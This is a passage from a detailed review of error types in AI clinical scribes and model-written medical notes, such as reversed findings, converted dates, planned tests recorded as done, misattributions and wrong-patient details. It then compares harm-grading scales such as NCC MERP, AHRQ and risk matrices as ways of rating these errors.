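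Timing errors also include mistakes about when a patient should act. In one consultation, the doctor described sudden weight gain as a warning sign that needed urgent contact, but the note attached it to the instruction to book a routine appointment. The model that labelled the groups in the census put such errors under negation, although they don't turn a yes into a no. Timing seems a better category, since the note still includes the advice to get in touch about weight gain and loses only the urgency.

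How much a timing error matters depends heavily on the complaint. A day's difference rarely matters for a stiff back but can matter a great deal for chest pain. In the census, the reviewing models rated only 2 of the 44 converted dates as highly important, while a separate grading against a written clinical rubric marked 12 as critical.

### Certainty

The ECG in the table is a status error because the note records a planned test as done. The next doctor who believes the note may look for a result that does not exist or assume the result was normal, and reception may never book the test. All three products in the census made this kind of error with planned investigations.

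In a related group of findings, notes recorded options as decisions. In one case, a clinician discussed a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as issued prescriptions. A later reader cannot tell from such a note which drug the patient took, or whether the patient took both.

In both status errors and invented examinations, the note records something the clinic did not do, but in a status error the act was mentioned. If a note lists an ECG as "performed" when it was only planned, the entry needs only a change to "to be booked". If nobody had mentioned an ECG, the entry would be a fabrication.

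A note can also present general advice as an observation. One suspected error in the census concerned a patient whose rash faded under pressure. During the consultation, the patient's rash was contrasted with the meningitis rash, which typically does not fade, but the note was worded as if a non-fading rash had been observed on this patient. This is a status error because it turns a hypothetical sign into an observed one, and it also reverses the actual finding. Both reviewing models rejected the suspected error, but a clinician from outside the team later judged it genuine and critical.

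The same clinician upheld two previously rejected errors about a medication list. The doctor had speculated about what the patient was taking, the patient gave an ambiguous "yes", and two products recorded the medicines in their notes as a confirmed current list. The "yes" may have confirmed the doctor's guess or only shown that the patient was listening, so a reviewer has to decide how certain the source was before deciding whether the note overstated it. This difficulty may help explain why the reviewing models upheld a smaller share of suspected certainty errors than of any other kind.

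### Value

The paracetamol error halves the maximum daily dose from 4 g to 2 g, even though the doctor had added "that's the full dose". The note's "500mg up to four times daily" is a complete instruction that a patient could follow, but it is wrong. A reviewer might still reasonably call the error an omission, because every word of the instruction comes from the consultation and only the number of tablets is missing.

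The census places the halved paracetamol dose in the large group of allergy and medication errors, which is classed as omission. The only group classed as value errors contains the altered diabetes results. Counting value errors by group would therefore miss the paracetamol error, although the dedicated search for wrong doses and measurements produced 37 upheld findings.

Errors of value and certainty can occur together, as when the HbA1c of "about 7.7%" became 7.0%. The number is wrong, and a rough recollection is presented as a firm result. Changing the figure to 7.7% would correct only the number. Because 7% is a common treatment target, a doctor who reads the wrong figure might see no reason to change the patient's medicines.

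Misread abbreviations can also produce wrong values. In the psychiatric study, the model rewrote a prescription for "Escitalopram 20mg n3" as 20 mg "three times a day". In Germany, "N3" is a pack size. Patients normally take escitalopram, an antidepressant, once a day, so anyone who followed the new wording would take far too much. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues had translated the notes into English before giving them to the model, which may have made the German code harder to recognise.

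A wrong drug name is harder to classify because it is not a quantity. In the census, the skin cream Cetraben became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The Next Web also reports a swap between two drugs with similar names. Such a swap is an omitted topic plus an invented one if the topic of the statement is the drug itself, but a single wrong value if the topic is what the doctor prescribed. The second reading is preferable because the names are so alike that the error is probably a single substitution. A study that limits value errors to numbers should state how it classifies these swaps.

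### The retracted thumb spica

Fox and colleagues had no class for one product's error about a thumb spica, a type of splint. The clinician suggested the splint and immediately withdrew the suggestion, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm", but the product's note contains "Thumb spica applied". The argument for a separate class is that the scribe recorded a withdrawn suggestion as the final decision.

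The ECG entry becomes correct if the reviewer changes "performed" to "planned", but the same change would not correct the spica entry, because the spica was no longer planned. The only accurate status would be "considered and rejected", which few clinicians would bother to record about a splint they mentioned briefly. The reviewer would instead delete the spica entry and check that the brace was in the note, much as they would with a fabrication.

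But the definition of a status error doesn't require the option to still be open. The spica is an extreme case because the note recorded a rejected option as done. The error also fits negation better than Fox and colleagues allow. The clinician said "not a thumb spica", and the note dropped the "not", just as the English summary dropped "null". The problem is therefore that the error fits two existing classes, not that it fits none.

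A separate class for retractions would also be hard to keep distinct from the others, because people correct themselves about all kinds of things. If a doctor says "two tablets, sorry, one" and the note records two, that is a value error. If a patient says "Monday, no, Tuesday" and the note records Monday, that is a timing error. A retraction class would separate both cases from the errors they most resemble, and readers of the totals could no longer tell whether a dose or a date was wrong.

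Retraction describes what happened in the conversation before the scribe made its mistake, so it would work better as an extra tag on a status, timing or value error. Developers could use the tag to test how well a scribe handles speakers who change their minds.

The evidence for a new class is also very limited, since all 11 findings come from one consultation. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this is too little to estimate a rate and present the case only as one way scribes can fail. Two products made the same mistake, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to one system, but a single awkward exchange could have confused both. Until someone tests more self-corrections, "status error" is an adequate label.

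### What a single class for inaccuracy hides

Many schemes put all four distortions into one class, such as "inaccuracy" or "hallucination". The census shows how much the four can differ. The table gives the number of upheld findings from each dedicated search, then the number of related groups that the program formed from the findings of all twelve searches. The two counts overlap, so they should not be added together.

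| Distortion | Upheld from the dedicated search | Related groups | Critical findings in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 24 | False denials (16); urgent warnings made routine (10) | 23 of 26 |
| Timing | 39 | Converted dates (44); invented years (21) | 14 of 65 |
| Certainty | 25 | Planned tests as done (32); options as prescriptions (14) | 44 of 46 |
| Value | 37 | Diabetes results (21) | 16 of 21 |

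Together, the groups contain 158 findings, of which 97 are critical. If a company stopped its scribe from writing calendar dates and years, the total would fall by 65 findings, or 41%, but critical findings would fall by only 14. A hospital that saw only a single figure for inaccuracy would think the scribe had become much safer, even though nearly all the false denials and imaginary tests remained.

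The exact proportions are not a reliable guide to other scribes. Language models assigned the grades, and earlier stages had already discarded many findings as unimportant, which raises the share graded critical in every row. Several groups are also based on very few consultations. The difference between timing and certainty is probably too large to come from the grading alone, although a different mix of patients could narrow it.

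The classes of error also need different checks, so a single count such as "Inaccuracy: 12" doesn't help a doctor decide where to look. A doctor who knows that a scribe tends to record planned tests as done can compare the note with the list of orders. That list won't reveal a false denial, so someone has to remember the conversation or go back to the recording. A wrong dose may show up when the note is compared with the prescription.

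Even a detailed scheme can hide these differences if it sorts errors by other criteria. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues built five main classes from their rewritten notes: clinical misinterpretation, attribution, content distortion, abbreviations and terminology, and sentence structure. The reversed statement about sleep and the narrowed statement about suicidality count as clinical misinterpretation. That class has 29 of the 134 errors in the 20 notes that the researchers counted in detail, but readers can't tell how many were reversals. The pack-size error counts as an abbreviation error, a class defined by what the model misread rather than by what the patient would be told to take.

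Such classes are useful for improving the prompt but less reliable for measuring how often each kind of error occurs. Three psychiatrists coded the 20 notes, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, just below the 0.67 that researchers commonly recommend.

Recent studies seldom count polarity and timing errors separately. Asgari and colleagues' negation type is a partial exception. Zaitseva and colleagues, who tested history-taking software, classify both incorrect temporal relationships and invented symptoms as hallucinations. They compared each history with a reference, field by field. The pain fields, which include onset and time course, fully matched in 96 of 100 simulated cases, while the list of symptoms by organ system fully matched in 88. That list consists largely of yes-or-no answers, so flipped answers might explain the lower figure, but missing or invented symptoms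 would also lower it.

A small study can reasonably put all wrong outputs in one class. Biro and colleagues had only ten across two products, too few to compare if divided among four types. With so few, they could have printed all ten, each with the line of transcript it altered.

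## Wrong speaker, wrong relative and wrong patient

A note can describe a symptom accurately but attribute it to the wrong person. For example, a woman at her husband's appointment might mention that she has had headaches all week, and the scribe might list headaches among his symptoms. This is a misattribution, because the statement is true of someone else in the room. It also fits the definition of a wrong-patient detail, because the headaches aren't the patient's.

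One sensible way to separate misattributions from wrong-patient details is by the detail's source. If the detail belongs to someone who spoke or was mentioned in the consultation, the error is a misattribution, and a reviewer can correct it from the transcript. If the detail came from another patient's record or another conversation, or has no source, it is a wrong-patient detail, and a reviewer can tell from the transcript only that it doesn't belong.

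### Speaker, relative and information source

A wrong-speaker error can matter even when the note assigns the symptom to the right person. If a patient's wife says that he keeps forgetting appointments, and the note reads "patient reports forgetting appointments," it implies that he is aware of the problem. A doctor assessing him for dementia would want to know that the observation came from his wife.

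In the census by Fox and colleagues, a scribe attributed the grandmother's breast cancer to the mother. Doctors usually give breast cancer more weight in a mother than in a grandmother when they estimate a patient's risk, so this error could lead to unnecessary tests. The entry contradicted the note's history section, so a careful reader could have noticed a problem without the transcript.

The third kind of misattribution gives the wrong source for a fact, as when a temperature the patient took at home appeared among the clinic's vital signs. The census groups this error with findings from examinations that never took place, although its scheme also has a category for "wrong person or source". Misattribution seems the better label, because the patient did take the temperature and adding "measured at home" would correct the entry. The rash in the telephone note is different because nobody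 examined it.

Misattributions are relatively easy to verify because, as Fox and colleagues explain, the transcript names the person, so a reviewer can check it. The dedicated search for a wrong person or source found 135 suspected errors, and the strict reviewing models upheld 28 of them (20.7%). Only the searches for wrong doses and fabricated content had a higher share upheld.

### Reports from live clinics

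Mock consultations between a clinician and one actor, such as those in PriMock57, include no companion whom a scribe could confuse with the patient. Real visits often include a parent, spouse or carer. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, sent from within a scribe app after real visits. The team removed comments unrelated to safety, then used software to group the remaining 390 by similarity of meaning.

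One group of 37 comments (9.5%) concerned misattribution and misidentification. Physicians complained that the scribe had assigned statements to the wrong person, confused the patient's history with the caregiver's, or misjudged who was at the appointment. In a separate survey, mostly of physicians who used other scribes, some reported that the software had trouble recognising speakers when several people attended.

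The 37 comments include incorrect past diagnoses as well as misattributions. Misspelt names and wrong pronouns are mostly in another group of 61 comments, together with complaints about overly formal language. The app covered 50,123 visits by 470 physicians, but 415 of the physicians sent no written comments and one sent 151, so the comments can't be used to calculate an error rate. Dai and colleagues therefore treat them as signals that problems exist. The comments are still useful evidence that scribes mix people up in ordinary practice, an error that simulated two-person visits could easily miss.

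### Three ways to get the wrong patient

Wrong-patient errors can look alike in the chart but arise at different points, so no single remedy prevents them all. The first example in the table comes from the census and the other two from studies of ordinary health records.

| How the error arises | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe invents an identity to fill a gap | A patient whose name is inaudible becomes "Gemzar" | Take the name, sex and date of birth from the record, or leave a visible blank |
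| A detail comes from another patient's record or conversation | A plan to change medication relies on another patient's laboratory results | Keep each patient's material separate before the model receives it |
| A correct document goes into the wrong chart | A surgical consent form is in another patient's file | Make the record software confirm the patient before it saves the document |

### Invented names and sexes

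Nobody in that consultation mentioned Gemzar, which is the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. The census contains 93 findings of an invented name or sex, from 34 consultations. Fox and colleagues estimate that these amount to about 49 distinct errors. All three products made such errors, and several notes from one product describe the patient as female from the first line although nobody had stated a sex.

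None of the products had a patient record to consult. The 93 findings make up 15% of the total, but excluding them lowers the share of notes with at least one verified failure only from 31.3% to 27.3%. Just 23 of the 177 flagged notes drop out, because the rest contain other failures.

The 27.3% applies only to scribes without a record. A record would supply most of the missing names and sexes and might prevent other errors, such as a wrong medication list. But a scribe with a record could still use a misheard name instead of the one in the record, and the census did not test cases where the two disagree.

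Fox and colleagues argue that the products' tendency to fill unknowns with specific details, instead of marking them as unknown, would carry over to real clinics. Every identity finding fits this pattern almost by definition, because a blank would not have been an error. The team did not count how often a product left a name or sex blank, so the census can't show whether the products usually invented one when it was unknown.

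Some test materials reward invented details. The ACI-Bench reference notes still contain unsupported names and ages, so a scribe that leaves out an unknown age could lose marks.

The models that graded severity marked 79 of the 93 findings as critical, while the reviewing models rated only 49 as highly important. How much an invented identity matters depends on which detail is wrong. A false name in a note that is already in the right chart may cause only confusion, but a wrong sex could change which diagnoses a later reader considers. Either error could make the reader wonder whether the whole note belongs to someone else.

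### Wrong dates of birth from a scribe with a camera

Identity errors can persist even when the scribe has more information. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) built a scribe that used sound and video. Ten Australian pharmacists wore camera glasses during simulated interviews about a patient's medicines, with the packages in view. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, then filled in fields for the patient's details and each medicine. The team used ten recordings to refine the instructions and 100 to test the scribe.

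The scribe filled in 2,114 of 2,160 fields correctly (98%). Of the 46 errors, ten were omissions and 36 were commissions (incorrect entries). Eleven commissions were in patient details: nine wrong dates of birth, one wrong name and one prawn allergy recorded as no known allergies. The allergy error is a false denial about the right patient, so only the other ten concern identity.

The scribe got 9% of dates of birth wrong. Its overall accuracy of 98% hides this because the test had 1,860 medication fields and only 100 dates of birth, one per interview. Clinics often use the date of birth to tell apart patients with the same name, so it is one of the worst fields to get wrong.

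The nine dates may not have been invented, as the names were. The scribe may have misheard a real date, which would be a distortion of value, or filled a gap with a plausible one. Accuracy on patient details ranged from 80% to 100% across pharmacists, so how people spoke or showed the information may have mattered. Menz and colleagues could not determine whether the differences came from the pharmacists or from the scribe.

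Video raised accuracy on patient details from 91% with sound alone to 96%. Accuracy on the strength and form of medicines rose much more, from 28% to 97%, because that information is printed on the package. A camera helps less with a date that the patient only says aloud. Taking the date from the patient's record would avoid both mishearing and guessing, and Menz and colleagues suggest linking the scribe to health or pharmacy records to improve accuracy.

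### Details from another patient

There is limited published evidence that scribes or chart summarisers carry one patient's details into another's note. There are plausible ways for it to happen, and some related cases, but these do not show how common the problem is.

Information can enter the wrong patient's chart when a single recording covers several patients. An entry in the AI Incident Database describes a physician who had left a hospital but was still on the invitation list for its liver rounds. In September 2024 his AI notetaker, Otter.ai, joined a meeting without him, then emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to all 65 people on the list. Both contained health information about seven patients. This was a privacy breach, and the entry does not report that any information reached the wrong chart. But software that drafted notes from such a recording would have to work out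 which patient each statement was about. The same problem would arise if a scribe were left running between two appointments.

Details can also come from examples in the prompt, as the unsuitable drug in Pakull and colleagues' tumour board reports did. This is probably the closest documented case of carry-over by a model, but it does not show that the model remembered earlier patients.

The chart may already contain another person's data. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* describes overwriting one patient's record with another's as a safety risk. The paper puts duplicates, where one patient has two records, at about 5% to 10% of hospital electronic records, but it gives no rate for the opposite problem, where one record mixes two patients' data. A model that faithfully summarises a mixed record will repeat the wrong history. A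 reviewer who checks the summary against the chart will find support for every word, so only the patient or an outside document is likely to reveal the mistake.

Patients found wrong-patient errors in their records before AI scribes were common. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of patients who could read their notes online. Of 356 descriptions of mistakes that patients considered very serious, 23 (6.5%) concerned the wrong patient. One patient's plan relied on someone else's laboratory results. Another patient found a stranger's history, which included the wrong sex, binge drinking and a family history of stomach cancer.

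The 6.5% is a share of serious complaints, not of notes, and the researchers did not check the complaints against the records. The category also combines different mechanisms. The borrowed laboratory results look like carry-over, while the stranger's history could equally be an entire note filed in the wrong chart.

### The right note in the wrong chart

A note filed in the wrong patient's chart may match the consultation it came from, in which case a reviewer with the transcript would give it a perfect score. The misfiling adds a false history to one patient's chart and leaves the visit out of the other's.

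An older paper, *Minimizing electronic health record patient-note mismatches* (Wilcox, Chen and Hripcsak, 2011), measured how often notes in an electronic record appeared to concern another patient. The rate was 0.5% before the introduction of a pop-up window and 0.3% afterwards. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.2% to 1.7% before and 0.1% to 1.1% after.

Clinicians had discovered only about 10% of the mismatches. A hospital that counted only the cases staff noticed would underestimate the problem about tenfold. The measurement predates AI scribes and covers one record system, so the rate and the 10% may not apply to current software.

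The usual causes of wrong-patient errors would affect a scribe too. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, lists 65 errors in identifying or selecting a patient. One physician clicked on a new patient's name but remained in the previous patient's record. If a physician made the same mistake before starting a scribe, the software could save an accurate note under the wrong name, and better speech recognition or a better language model would not prevent this.

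*Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* recounts the death of a patient whose team withheld resuscitation during a cardiac arrest because they had opened another patient's record, which contained a do-not-resuscitate order. The order was filed correctly, so this was not a documentation error, but a misfiled order could mislead a team that had opened the correct chart.

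### Where wrong-patient errors go in the published schemes

None of the main schemes for scribe errors has a class for wrong-patient errors. The table shows where three errors would probably go instead, judging by their written definitions. The test result in the last column belongs to another patient, and nobody mentioned it in the consultation.

| Scheme | Grandmother's cancer under the mother | Invented name | Another patient's test result |
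|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues (CREOLA) | Hallucination: fabrication | Hallucination: fabrication | Hallucination: fabrication, or contextual |
| Hose and colleagues; Biro and colleagues | Wrong output | Addition | Addition |
| Fox and colleagues | Wrong output: wrong person or source | Addition: fabricated content | Addition: fabricated content |
| Taylor and colleagues | Accidental inclusion | Hallucination | Hallucination |
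| Zhu and colleagues | Inaccuracy | Fabrication | Fabrication |

A correct note in the wrong chart fits none of these classes. A physician using the Davis form might never see such a note, because the form is for reviewing a draft from the physician's own visit.

The gap probably reflects how researchers designed the schemes and tests. Most schemes sort errors by how the text departs from its source, so an invented name would fall into the same class as an invented symptom. Many of the tests also use one recording or script per note, without a chart, so a scribe can't include details from another patient's record or save the note in the wrong chart. Researchers would therefore have little reason to add a class for wrong-patient errors.

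Bell and colleagues instead extended an earlier classification with categories drawn from patients' own descriptions. A patient who opens a note about a stranger will describe it that way. The resulting category makes such errors visible, but a hospital can't tell from it whether to correct the scribe, the chart or the filing step.

In scribe studies, tagging wrong-patient errors would work better than adding another error class for them. A reviewer could label an invented name as a fabrication and also tag it as "wrong patient, invented", with separate tags for carried-over details and misfiled notes. The class totals would stay comparable with other studies, and readers could still count the identity errors. Reviewers would need the chart as well as the transcript to use all three tags, and for suspected carry-over they might also need the records of patients seen just before.

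## Scales for grading how harmful an error could be

Hospitals have long graded the harm that medical errors cause, and several studies of model-written notes borrow from hospital scales. These scales don't fit draft notes well, because they grade events that have happened to patients, and most errors in a draft note haven't harmed anyone when a reviewer finds them.

### The NCC MERP index of medication errors

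In 1996 the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), an American body, decided that medication errors needed a standard set of categories. The current index (NCC MERP, 2022) has nine categories.

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| C | The error reached the patient and did no harm |
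| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm that there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it |
| E | The error may have contributed to temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | The error may have contributed to temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one |
| G | The error may have contributed to permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed an intervention to stay alive |
| I | The error may have contributed to the patient's death |

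A reporter finds the category by answering yes-or-no questions in the official flowchart (NCC MERP, 2001). The first questions ask whether an actual error occurred and whether it reached the patient, and later ones cover the harm. A revision by NCC MERP introduced the phrase "may have contributed", widened categories E to I, and added pain to the definition of harm. The wider wording suits errors in records because a wrong note is rarely the only cause of an injury.

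The letters don't form an even scale. A patient in category H may need resuscitation and then recover fully, while a patient in category G never recovers fully. An average category for a set of errors would therefore mean very little.

### The AHRQ harm scale

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes the Common Formats, shared definitions for reporting safety events of all kinds. AHRQ uses three categories, which are incidents that reached a patient, near misses that did not, and unsafe conditions that make an event more likely.

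The formats include a harm scale, which in version 1.2 has grades for mild, moderate and severe harm. The Oregon Patient Safety Commission's *What was the extent of harm to the patient?*, a question on a state reporting form, uses the same three names. Severe harm interferes significantly with a patient's functioning or quality of life, and moderate harm interferes with them less. Mild harm means minimal symptoms, or an injury that leads only to extra treatment, monitoring or time in hospital.

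Reporters using the Oregon form grade the harm that remains after staff have discovered the incident and tried to limit the damage. In one version, they must estimate the patient's future condition, "taking the likely effects of treatment into account". So even grading real events involves some forecasting, though the reporter at least knows which patient the error reached and how that patient was doing afterwards.

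### Severity and likelihood in a risk matrix

Companies that sell clinical software have to consider harm before the product is used in patient care. In England, the standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 to the organisations that adopt it. According to NHS guidance, a manufacturer must set up a clinical risk management system, analyse the clinical risks and present the findings to the adopter. The NHS is reviewing both standards, and its *Clinical Risk Management* page for DCB0129 gave 11 September 2026 as the closing date for comments.

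The usual tool is a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. Each cell gives a level of risk, which some versions calculate by multiplying the severity and likelihood scores. ISO 14971, the international standard that medical-device makers follow, also defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity.

The severity grades in these matrices can depend on the number of patients as well as the injury. In the NHS severity table, a hazard that could kill one patient is "major", and one that could kill several is "catastrophic". A severe injury with a quick expected recovery is "considerable" for one patient and "major" for several. This matters for scribes because a software fault can recur in every clinic that uses the product. The manufacturer has to consider all the patients it could affect, including those that a reviewer grading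 a single note doesn't see.

A 2026 copy of *Model matrix*, a general matrix from England's former National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA), grades the consequences of an event from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Its lowest grade for patient safety is a minimal injury that needs little or no treatment, so it has no separate grade for an error that injures nobody.

### Grading harm that has not happened

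One scribe in the census recorded a fabricated aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain. Fox and colleagues point out that the entry could lead staff to withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack, which makes it a good test case for harm scales.

This error could fall into almost any category of the NCC MERP index, depending on what happens after the scribe makes it. If the doctor deletes the entry before anyone acts on it, the error is in category B. If a colleague reads the entry and withholds aspirin, the error could be in category C if the patient recovers anyway, or category I if the patient dies.

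A reviewer who has only the draft must guess what would happen because of an error. The reviewer might assume that the doctor signs the note without noticing the error, that a colleague believes the allergy list, and that the patient doesn't mention taking aspirin every day. The reviewer also has to guess whether the chest pain comes from the heart. Two sensible reviewers could disagree about any of these assumptions and give different grades, even if they agree on what is wrong with the note.

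The hospital scales give odd results if applied unchanged. The NCC MERP index treats an omission as an error that reaches the patient, which makes sense for a missed dose. Taken literally, the rule would put an allergy missing from an unsigned draft in category C or above, while an invented allergy in the same draft would stay in category B. Under the Common Formats, an error that the doctor corrects before signing looks most like a near miss, and a scribe that keeps making such errors looks like an unsafe condition, but neither label distinguishes dangerous errors from trivial ones.

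### Definitions in the note studies

Researchers therefore grade potential harm instead of actual harm. One of the scales below comes from *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven commercial scribes on recordings of eight simulated consultations. Another, adapted from the AHRQ scale, comes from *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Raghu Subramanian and colleagues, 2024).

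| Study | Grades | What a high grade means | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues (CREOLA) | Minor, major | Major: uncorrected, the error could change diagnosis or management | Doctors who check the note |
| Taylor and colleagues | 0 to 5 | 5: potential for serious and imminent harm | The physician who saw the patient |
| Draper and colleagues | 1 to 5 | 4: delays diagnosis or affects treatment; 5: fatal | Four doctors, whose grades the study averages |
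| Fox and colleagues | Peripheral, supporting, critical | Critical: the error would plausibly change clinical action or safety | Language models with a written rubric |
| Williams and colleagues | 0 to 7 | 4: potential for permanent harm | Two hospital physicians per summary |

Hose and colleagues use three grades of "clinical significance": low, moderate and high.

An error's grade in CREOLA depends on whether it could change a decision, and the rubric of Fox and colleagues is similar. The scale of Williams and colleagues grades errors by injury instead. If a patient follows the note that halved a paracetamol dose, the treatment has changed, so the error is major in CREOLA. But the likely result is a few days of worse pain, and the lowest step above zero on the Williams scale covers mild, transient pain. A study that grades errors by their effect on decisions will therefore tend to rate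 more of them as serious than a study that grades by injury, even on the same notes.

Small differences in wording matter too. CREOLA grades errors by what they *could* change, while Fox and colleagues grade them by what they *would plausibly* change. Draper and colleagues have a middle grade for details a doctor might consider when making a diagnosis and a higher grade for details crucial to it, but CREOLA's "major" grade could cover both.

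Taylor and colleagues define the two ends of their scale and leave the rest to the physician's judgement. A 0 means negligible risk "to the patient, physician, or health system", so a legal or financial problem could raise the grade without any danger to the patient. Their published examples show how much the context matters:

- A note that left out a visit to a spine clinic, and said that a referral would follow, received a 1.
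- A note that gave the patient a spouse's anxiety medicine received a 2.
- A note that wrongly had the patient on methadone received a 3, and one that wrongly gave the patient diabetes received a 4.
- A note that omitted a CT scan the clinician had discussed received a 5.

Each grade may have been right for that patient. A missing scan matters much more if the doctor suspects cancer than if the scan was routine. But a reader without the context can't tell why a scan was graded 5 and a clinic visit 1, and a different physician would have little guidance for grading the next missing scan.

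Fox and colleagues' rubric has fewer grades and a written definition for each. Of the 617 census findings with a grade, 476 were critical, 140 supporting and one peripheral. The census filtered out minor errors before grading, so these figures don't show that three-quarters of all scribe errors are critical.

### Harm in physicians' and a model's discharge summaries

Williams and colleagues compared the potential harm of errors in human-written and model-written discharge summaries. They had GPT-4 Turbo, now long superseded, write the narrative part of the summary for 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco, using the earlier notes from each stay. Fourteen hospital physicians, two per stay, then looked for errors in the model's version and the version by the patient's own physician, without knowing which was which.

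The reviewers checked both the physician's summary and the model's against all the earlier notes, so they did not assume the physician's was correct. They gave every error a harm score from 0 to 7 and then scored each summary as a whole. When both reviewers had found the same error, an adjudicator merged the two entries and averaged the scores. The results also appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025.

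| | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions per summary | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Mean harm score per error | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Errors with a score of 4 or more | 6 | 5 |
| Mean harm score per whole summary | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Whole summaries with a score of 4 or more | 1 | 0 |

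The model's errors were individually no more harmful than the physicians', but there were more of them, and reviewers judged the model's summaries more harmful overall. The score per error alone would suggest that the two were equally safe. The model's score per summary was more than twice as high, but calling its summaries "more than twice as harmful" makes the difference sound worse than it is, since 0.84 is still below the level for mild and passing distress.

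Ten of the 11 errors that scored 4 or more were omissions, and none was a hallucination. The exact split could be due to chance because there were so few serious errors, but a safety check for hallucinations alone would have missed all 11.

Williams and colleagues suspect that, despite the blinding, reviewers could sometimes recognise the physicians' versions because they had distinctive abbreviations and more blanked-out names. Reviewers who did might have judged the model more harshly or more kindly. Eight reviewers did badly enough on two practice cases to meet the study's criteria for retraining, which suggests that even classifying the errors was hard.

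### Severity alone or severity times likelihood

Asgari and colleagues place errors in a risk matrix, which Draper and colleagues describe as combining clinical impact with probability of occurrence. Draper and colleagues grade only severity, but acknowledge that a full risk assessment would also need the probability, perhaps as a multiplier.

The main reason to grade likelihood as well as severity is that almost any error can kill someone if enough goes wrong afterwards. The top grade in Draper and colleagues' scale explicitly includes a "domino effect in the long run". A missing smoking history, for example, could delay a diagnosis of lung cancer, though in most patients it won't. A rater who considers only the worst case will give it the same grade as a tenfold overdose.

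However, "likelihood" can mean several things, and mixing them up causes mistakes. The expected harm from one kind of error is roughly this product:

*errors per note × chance that the error stays in the record × chance that it then injures someone × severity of the injury*

Draper and colleagues add up the severity of every error in a consultation, so an error that occurs ten times is counted ten times. Multiplying that total by how often the error occurs would count frequency twice. Their score omits the chance that an uncorrected error injures someone, and a study of notes cannot measure that chance without following patients.

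Likelihood, the first term, is easier to measure, but measuring it for rare errors takes a large sample. Each scribe in Draper and colleagues' study wrote eight notes. If none of a scribe's notes had a fatal error, and the notes were a random sample of its work, the true share of its notes with a fatal error could still be as high as 31% (the upper 95% limit). Hose and colleagues tested a scribe on only 11 visits and found 66 errors, of which 55% were of low significance, 45% were moderate and none were high. Samples of this size are too small to support a "very low" likelihood rating.

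Multiplying severity by frequency also gives very different risks the same score. On a five-by-five matrix, a trivial error that happens constantly scores 5, as does a catastrophic error that almost never happens. A clinic might tolerate the first for years but refuse to buy a product that makes the second.

Reporting the two quantities separately avoids this. In Draper and colleagues' results, 18.8% of hallucinations had a severity of 4 or more, compared with 17.6% of factual inaccuracies and 5.3% of omissions. But omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of the high-severity errors. A doctor therefore has more reason to worry about a given hallucination than a given omission, but a manufacturer that wants to remove most of the serious errors should start with omissions.

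### Whether expected review should lower the grade

CREOLA and the Davis form both grade an error by the harm it could cause if it remains uncorrected. This can seem unfair, because the clinician is supposed to read and correct the scribe's draft.

The hospital scales offer some support for taking review into account when grading an error in a draft. The Oregon form includes staff actions that limited the damage, and the NCC MERP index puts every intercepted error in category B, however dangerous it was. But these scales record interventions that have already happened, while lowering a draft error's grade because someone will review it assumes that the reviewer will catch the error, which may not happen.

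The right assumption about review would also vary from one doctor to another. In the Davis pilot, individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the scribe's words on average, and 143 of 960 notes entered the record unedited. Some of those notes may have needed no edits. Still, a grade that assumes careful review at Davis would be misleading at a clinic where doctors sign without reading, and a clinic that lowered such a grade to account for its own review would be counting review twice.

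A better argument for considering review is that some errors are much easier to notice than others. A doctor will probably catch a body temperature of 13.7°C because it is absurd, but may miss a line wrongly saying that the patient denied swelling, because it reads like any other. Engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis, a method for ranking the ways a system can fail, rate how easily someone would detect a fault separately from how serious it is. A study of clinical notes could do the same. It would still grade severity as if the error went uncorrected, and the second rating would show doctors which errors they are likely to overlook.

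Manufacturers must decide whether a product is safe enough to sell, so under ISO 14971 they also evaluate the risk that remains after their safety measures. If clinician review is one of those measures, they need evidence that it works.

### Whether several small errors add up

Published scores differ in how they weigh several modest errors against one serious error. Taylor and colleagues give each note up to one point for each of their four error types and subtract 0.2 for every step of severity. A flawless note scores 4. A note with one error of the highest severity scores 3.0, and a note with three errors of severity 2, each of a different type, scores 2.8. Three modest errors therefore lower the score more than one error that poses a serious and imminent danger.

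Taylor and colleagues report that only 11 of the 356 notes scored below 3, but that count would not include a note with a single grade 5 error and nothing else wrong. Small errors of the same type don't accumulate, because the form records one rating for all the omissions in a note.

Draper and colleagues calculated two totals, which they call Impact Scores. The linear score adds up the errors' average severity grades, *w*. The exponential score adds up *e^w* − *e* for each error, so that serious errors dominate the total.

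| Grade | Meaning | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not relevant | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Negligible, such as a brand name for a generic drug | 2 | 4.67 |
| 3 | Could bear on diagnosis or treatment | 3 | 17.4 |
| 4 | Crucial to diagnosis or treatment | 4 | 51.9 |
| 5 | Fatal | 5 | 146 |

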